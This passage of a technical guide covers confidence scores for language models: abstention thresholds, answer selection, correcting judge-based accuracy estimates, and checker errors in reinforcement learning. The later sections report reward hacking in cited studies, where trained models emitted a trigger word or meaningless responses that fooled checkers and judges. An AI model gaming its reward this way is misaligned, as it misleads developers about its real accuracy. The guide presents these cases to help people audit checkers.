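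Fitting a separate curve to each domain can also raise the AUROC of all the domains pooled, without changing the order of answers within any domain. Recalibrated scores are higher on average in domains where more answers are right, so the pooled AUROC can be high even if the estimator cannot tell right answers from wrong ones within any domain. The same can happen when claims from easy and hard topics are pooled.

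## Acting on the score: abstaining, measuring accuracy and training

Which test results matter most depends on how the score will be used. If a system withholds doubtful answers, its scores need to be accurate probabilities near the cut-off. Choosing the best of ten answers to one question only requires scores that rank those answers correctly. A judge used to measure a model's accuracy can make many mistakes, as long as the rate of each kind is known. Training is the most demanding use, because it changes the model in whatever way raises the score, even if the answers get worse.

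### When to withhold an answer

Suppose an insurer uses a model to answer customers' questions. A right answer is worth €10 to the company, a wrong one costs it €90, and a refusal costs €5 because the customer has to wait for an employee. An answer with probability *p* of being right is worth 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*) on average, and a refusal is worth −5. In general, if a right answer gains *G*, a wrong one costs *C* and a refusal costs *R*, answering is better when

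$$p > \frac{C-R}{G+C}$$

The insurer's threshold is (90 − 5)/(10 + 90) = 0.85. If its employees were so busy that a refusal cost €30, the threshold would fall to 0.60.

Calibration errors matter only if they move a score across the threshold. If an estimator gives 0.97 to answers that are right 99% of the time, the insurer still makes the correct decision. If it gives 0.90 to answers that are right 75% of the time, the insurer loses an average of €15 on each one, when refusing would have cost €5.

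Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how a good ranking can still lead to bad decisions. They trained a selector to predict whether Qwen3-14B's short factual answers were right, calibrated it on 500 TriviaQA questions, and released only answers that scored above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. On new TriviaQA questions, the selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Using calibrated P(True) scores from the original model instead released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

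The researchers then applied the selector to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, without recalibrating it. Its AUROC was still 0.787, but only 54% of the answers it released at the 0.65 threshold were right, and only 66% at the 0.85 threshold. Under the study's scoring rule, refusing every question would have scored better than using the selector. Part of the shortfall came from exact-match grading, which had rejected some right answers. After a partial human review, the selector's score was indistinguishable from the score for refusing every question.

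A builder might prefer to state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that the answer was right. Larger models may do better. In an earlier test that Moon describes, four frontier models refused more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than a model that always refused.

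It is therefore safer to have a program compare the score with the threshold. This guarantees that a higher threshold never releases more answers, but the scores still need to be calibrated on similar questions. When Moon calibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, another set of factual questions, at a threshold of 0.75 the program did worse than the models' own refusals.

How well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones determines how many right answers the system has to withhold to reach a given error rate. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), calibrated scores had an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the same reduction would still have meant withholding about 28%.

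A builder who does not yet know the costs can compare estimators over all possible thresholds. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for this. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For *N* answers, AURC is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident, and so on up to all *N*, so lower is better. Estimator A in the five-answer example at the start ranked its answers right, right, wrong, right, wrong, which gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5 and an AURC of 0.20. Estimator B ranked all three right answers first, so its AURC is 0.13. AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether answers scored 0.85 are right about 85% of the time, as a threshold of 0.85 assumes.

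### Choosing among answers to one question

A system that picks the best of several answers compares only answers to the same question. A high AUROC pooled across questions may show only that an estimator can tell easy questions from hard ones, not that it can pick a right answer. Calibration does not matter here, since adding 0.2 to every candidate's score leaves the choice unchanged.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested four scores based on token probabilities, including a version of self-certainty, with five reasoning models on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. In all 20 pairings of model and score, the score was better at separating questions the model usually got right from those it usually got wrong than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to chance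 at separating responses to the same question.

Signs of a question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while signs of correctness were weaker and appeared mostly near the end. Zhou and colleagues therefore used early certainty to decide how many responses to sample and late certainty to weight the votes. Their method averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for an ordinary vote over 256 responses, and generated 17.6% as many tokens. The saving in tokens came from using early certainty, while weighting the votes helped some models more than others.

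Even a perfect ranking may not help if the system uses it badly. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, while the fifth gives the right answer and scores 2. Picking the highest-scoring response gives the right answer, but adding up the scores for each answer gives the wrong one, by 4 to 2.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) proposes testing how often a right response scores higher than a wrong response to the same question. A builder can compute this from questions with at least one right and one wrong response. Comparing the accuracy of the chosen answers with that of a random candidate is also worthwhile, because users will notice that difference.

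### Measuring a model's accuracy with an imperfect judge

If a judge accepts 70% of a model's answers, the model's accuracy is probably not 70%. Let θ be the true accuracy, *a* the true acceptance rate (the share of right answers the judge accepts) and *f* the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). The observed acceptance rate is then

$$p = \theta a + (1-\theta) f$$

Solving for θ gives

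$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{a-f}$$

With *p* = 0.70, *a* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.10, the true accuracy is 0.60/0.80 = 75%. As a check, if 750 of 1,000 answers are right, the judge accepts 675 of them and 25 of the 250 wrong ones. That makes 700 accepted answers, which matches *p* = 0.70.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the measured model's true accuracy. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. Uncorrected scores also make models look more alike. If a judge misgrades 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, models with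 true accuracies of 75% and 65% would score 70% and 62%.

The correction adds uncertainty, because someone has to estimate *a* and *f* from answers that people have graded. If the judge grades *n* answers, and people separately grade *m*₁ right and *m*₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(a-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 a(1-a)}{m_1}\right]$$

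Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers, and people grade 200 and find 150 right and 50 wrong. The corrected accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of 6.3 percentage points, while the uncorrected 70% has a misleadingly small margin of 2.8. Using only the 200 human grades would give a margin of 6.0, so the judge adds nothing here. It would help slightly if it graded many more answers, or a lot if the same error rates could be reused for other models. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preference data and found that none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human grading alone, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier test.

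### Why a judge's error rates may not carry over

Reusing a judge's error rates saves labelling, but it assumes those rates stay the same in the new setting. If only the share of right answers changes, the correction still works, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations. But the kinds of mistakes in the answers usually change too. A judge may be more accurate on mathematics than on biology, or may easily detect a weak model's blunders but miss a stronger model's plausible errors. If the false acceptance rate in the new domain is 30% instead of 10%, an observed acceptance rate of 70% means a true accuracy of 67%, not 75%.

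*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which the correction made things worse. The denominator in the formula, *a* − *f*, is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, its *J* was 0.40 in mathematics but only 0.09 in biology. For Qwen 2.5 7B's biology answers, its *J* was 0.38.

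In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The gap grew because dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Shared error rates also failed in mathematics, where *J* did not differ clearly between the models. The two were almost equally accurate, but the corrected estimate put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

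A method called PPI++ was more reliable. It starts with the accuracy that people found on a sample of the model's answers, then adds the judge's acceptance rate on the full set minus its rate on the sample, multiplied by a weight. If people find 74% of the sample right, and the judge accepts 69% of the sample and 70% of the full set, a weight of 0.7 gives 0.74 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 74.7%. The weight shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, which moves the estimate closer to the accuracy people found. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at about 15 points.

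Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates and *J* separately for each model, with confidence intervals. For a comparison across domains, it makes sense to report them for each domain too. When *J* is low or differs widely between models or domains, the remedy is to make a weaker claim or have humans grade more answers, because no formula can recover information missing from the judge's verdicts.

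### What checker errors do to training

In reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, a model writes several responses to each question and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. A right response earns an average reward of 1 minus the false rejection rate, and a wrong response earns the false acceptance rate. The difference is the same *J*:

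$$J = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}$$

*Checking the Checkers* reports error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, so its *J* was 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so its *J* was 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. If the errors are random, the second checker provides a little over half as much learning signal as the first. A checker with a *J* of 0 provides no learning signal, and one with a negative *J* makes training favour wrong answers.

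The survey's central finding, from 58 studies, is that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers *J* to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. At the same *J*, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections.

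Errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word. The model learned to produce the word instead of solving the problems, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

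*J* measured before training is a poor predictor of this. Suppose that, before training, 1% of a model's wrong responses contain a feature that makes the checker accept them, and the checker makes no other mistakes. Its *J* is then 0.99. But training rewards the feature, so the model may produce it more and more often until the checker accepts nearly every wrong response.

Systematic errors that give the model nothing to exploit do less harm. Weak test suites raised the training reward in one study without changing accuracy on held-out tests. Wrong reference answers gradually lowered accuracy as their share rose. The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

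### A detailed case: rules and models as checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule-based and model-based checkers before and during training. They had GPT-4o compare 8,000 responses to mathematics problems with the reference answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people (κ = 0.93). The rules rarely accepted a wrong answer, but they missed some right ones, especially from stronger models, which solved problems with more complicated answers. They missed far more outside mathematics, recognising only 35% to 58% of right answers on WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance.

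The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with hybrid checkers, in which a model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. Using an ordinary small reasoning model for this raised Qwen's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 with the rules alone to 57.3, and made training take 25.7% longer.

Next, they fine-tuned that small model to check answers. Among answers the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned version recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and the answers it accepted were more often right. But it worked less well as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades of the same responses fell, because the model being trained had learned to write meaningless responses that the checker accepted.

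The table shows the best result from each run, including runs with general-verifier, a checker fine-tuned by other researchers. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Training questions | Rules alone | Rules plus the researchers' fine-tuned checker | Rules plus general-verifier | Step at which the fine-tuned checker's reward and GPT-4o's grades parted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 | about 450 |
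| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 | about 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 | about 200 |

A training run without exploitation does not prove that a checker is safe. Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers on deliberately deceptive responses, and some that had not been exploited in training accepted many of them. The researchers suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find these faults. Checkers that give a verdict without writing out any reasoning were much harder to fool. In one training run with such a checker, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout.

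### When hybrid checking helps

Hybrid checking uses the fact that rules rarely accept wrong answers, so only their rejections need a second look. But nearly all wrong answers are among those rejections, and the second checker can accept them by mistake. If it rescues a share *r* of the right answers that the rules rejected, and the rules accept no wrong answers, then *J* changes by

$$r \times \text{false rejection rate of the rules} - \text{false acceptance rate of the second checker}$$

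On MATH-500, the rules reject 10.4% of right answers. Even a second checker that accepted all of these would lower *J* if it also accepted more than 10.4% of wrong answers. The language model in the survey accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, so adding it to the rules would lower *J* from 0.90 to about 0.65, assuming its error rates are the same on the answers the rules reject. In general science, where rules may miss half of the right answers, a second checker could raise *J* much more.

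Tao and colleagues combine the two kinds of checker by using rules to put each response in a higher or lower band of rewards, and a reward model to rank the responses within each band. With narrow bands, a response that the rules reject can never receive a higher reward than one they accept. The ranking also provides a learning signal when the rules accept every response to a question or reject every one. On problems with hard-to-check answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for training on rules alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone. A correct answer that the rules reject still receives a lower reward than it should.

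Neither design removes the risk of exploitation. According to *Checking the Checkers*, researchers have not shown that any remedy handles random, systematic and exploitable errors together, and they have tested each defence against exploitation on only one task or a few models.

### Auditing the checker again as the model changes

Training can change the responses a model writes, so error rates measured beforehand may no longer apply. *Checking the Checkers* therefore recommends measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own responses at both the start and the end of training. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the reward became misleading after 200 to 450 steps, so checks during training are also worthwhile.

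At each check, people can grade samples of accepted and rejected responses, as they would when testing an estimator. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 responses at each of two checks.

| | Before training | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses the checker accepts | 700 | 900 |
| Share of accepted responses that are wrong | 4% | 30% |
| Share of rejected responses that are right | 25% | 10% |
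| True accuracy | 75% | 64% |
| False acceptance rate | 11% | 75% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 2% |
| *J* | 0.79 | 0.23 |

At the second check, 270 of the 900 accepted responses and 90 of the 100 rejected ones are wrong, so the false acceptance rate is 270/360, or 75%. The average reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.90, while accuracy has fallen by 11 percentage points.

Between these checks, a stronger model can grade a few hundred responses from every saved version, as GPT-4o did for Huang and colleagues. If its grades stop rising while the reward continues to rise, the developer should pause the run, read the newly accepted responses, and repair the checker before continuing from an earlier version. The developer should also test that the checker always rejects empty and irrelevant responses.

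The stronger model should have no part in the reward, but keeping it out does not make it fully independent. In one study in the survey, training against a reasoning judge produced responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. People therefore still need to grade some responses. If the estimator used in training will later be used to decide which answers users see, it also needs recalibrating on the trained model's answers, because training may have taught the model to write wrong answers that score above the threshold.
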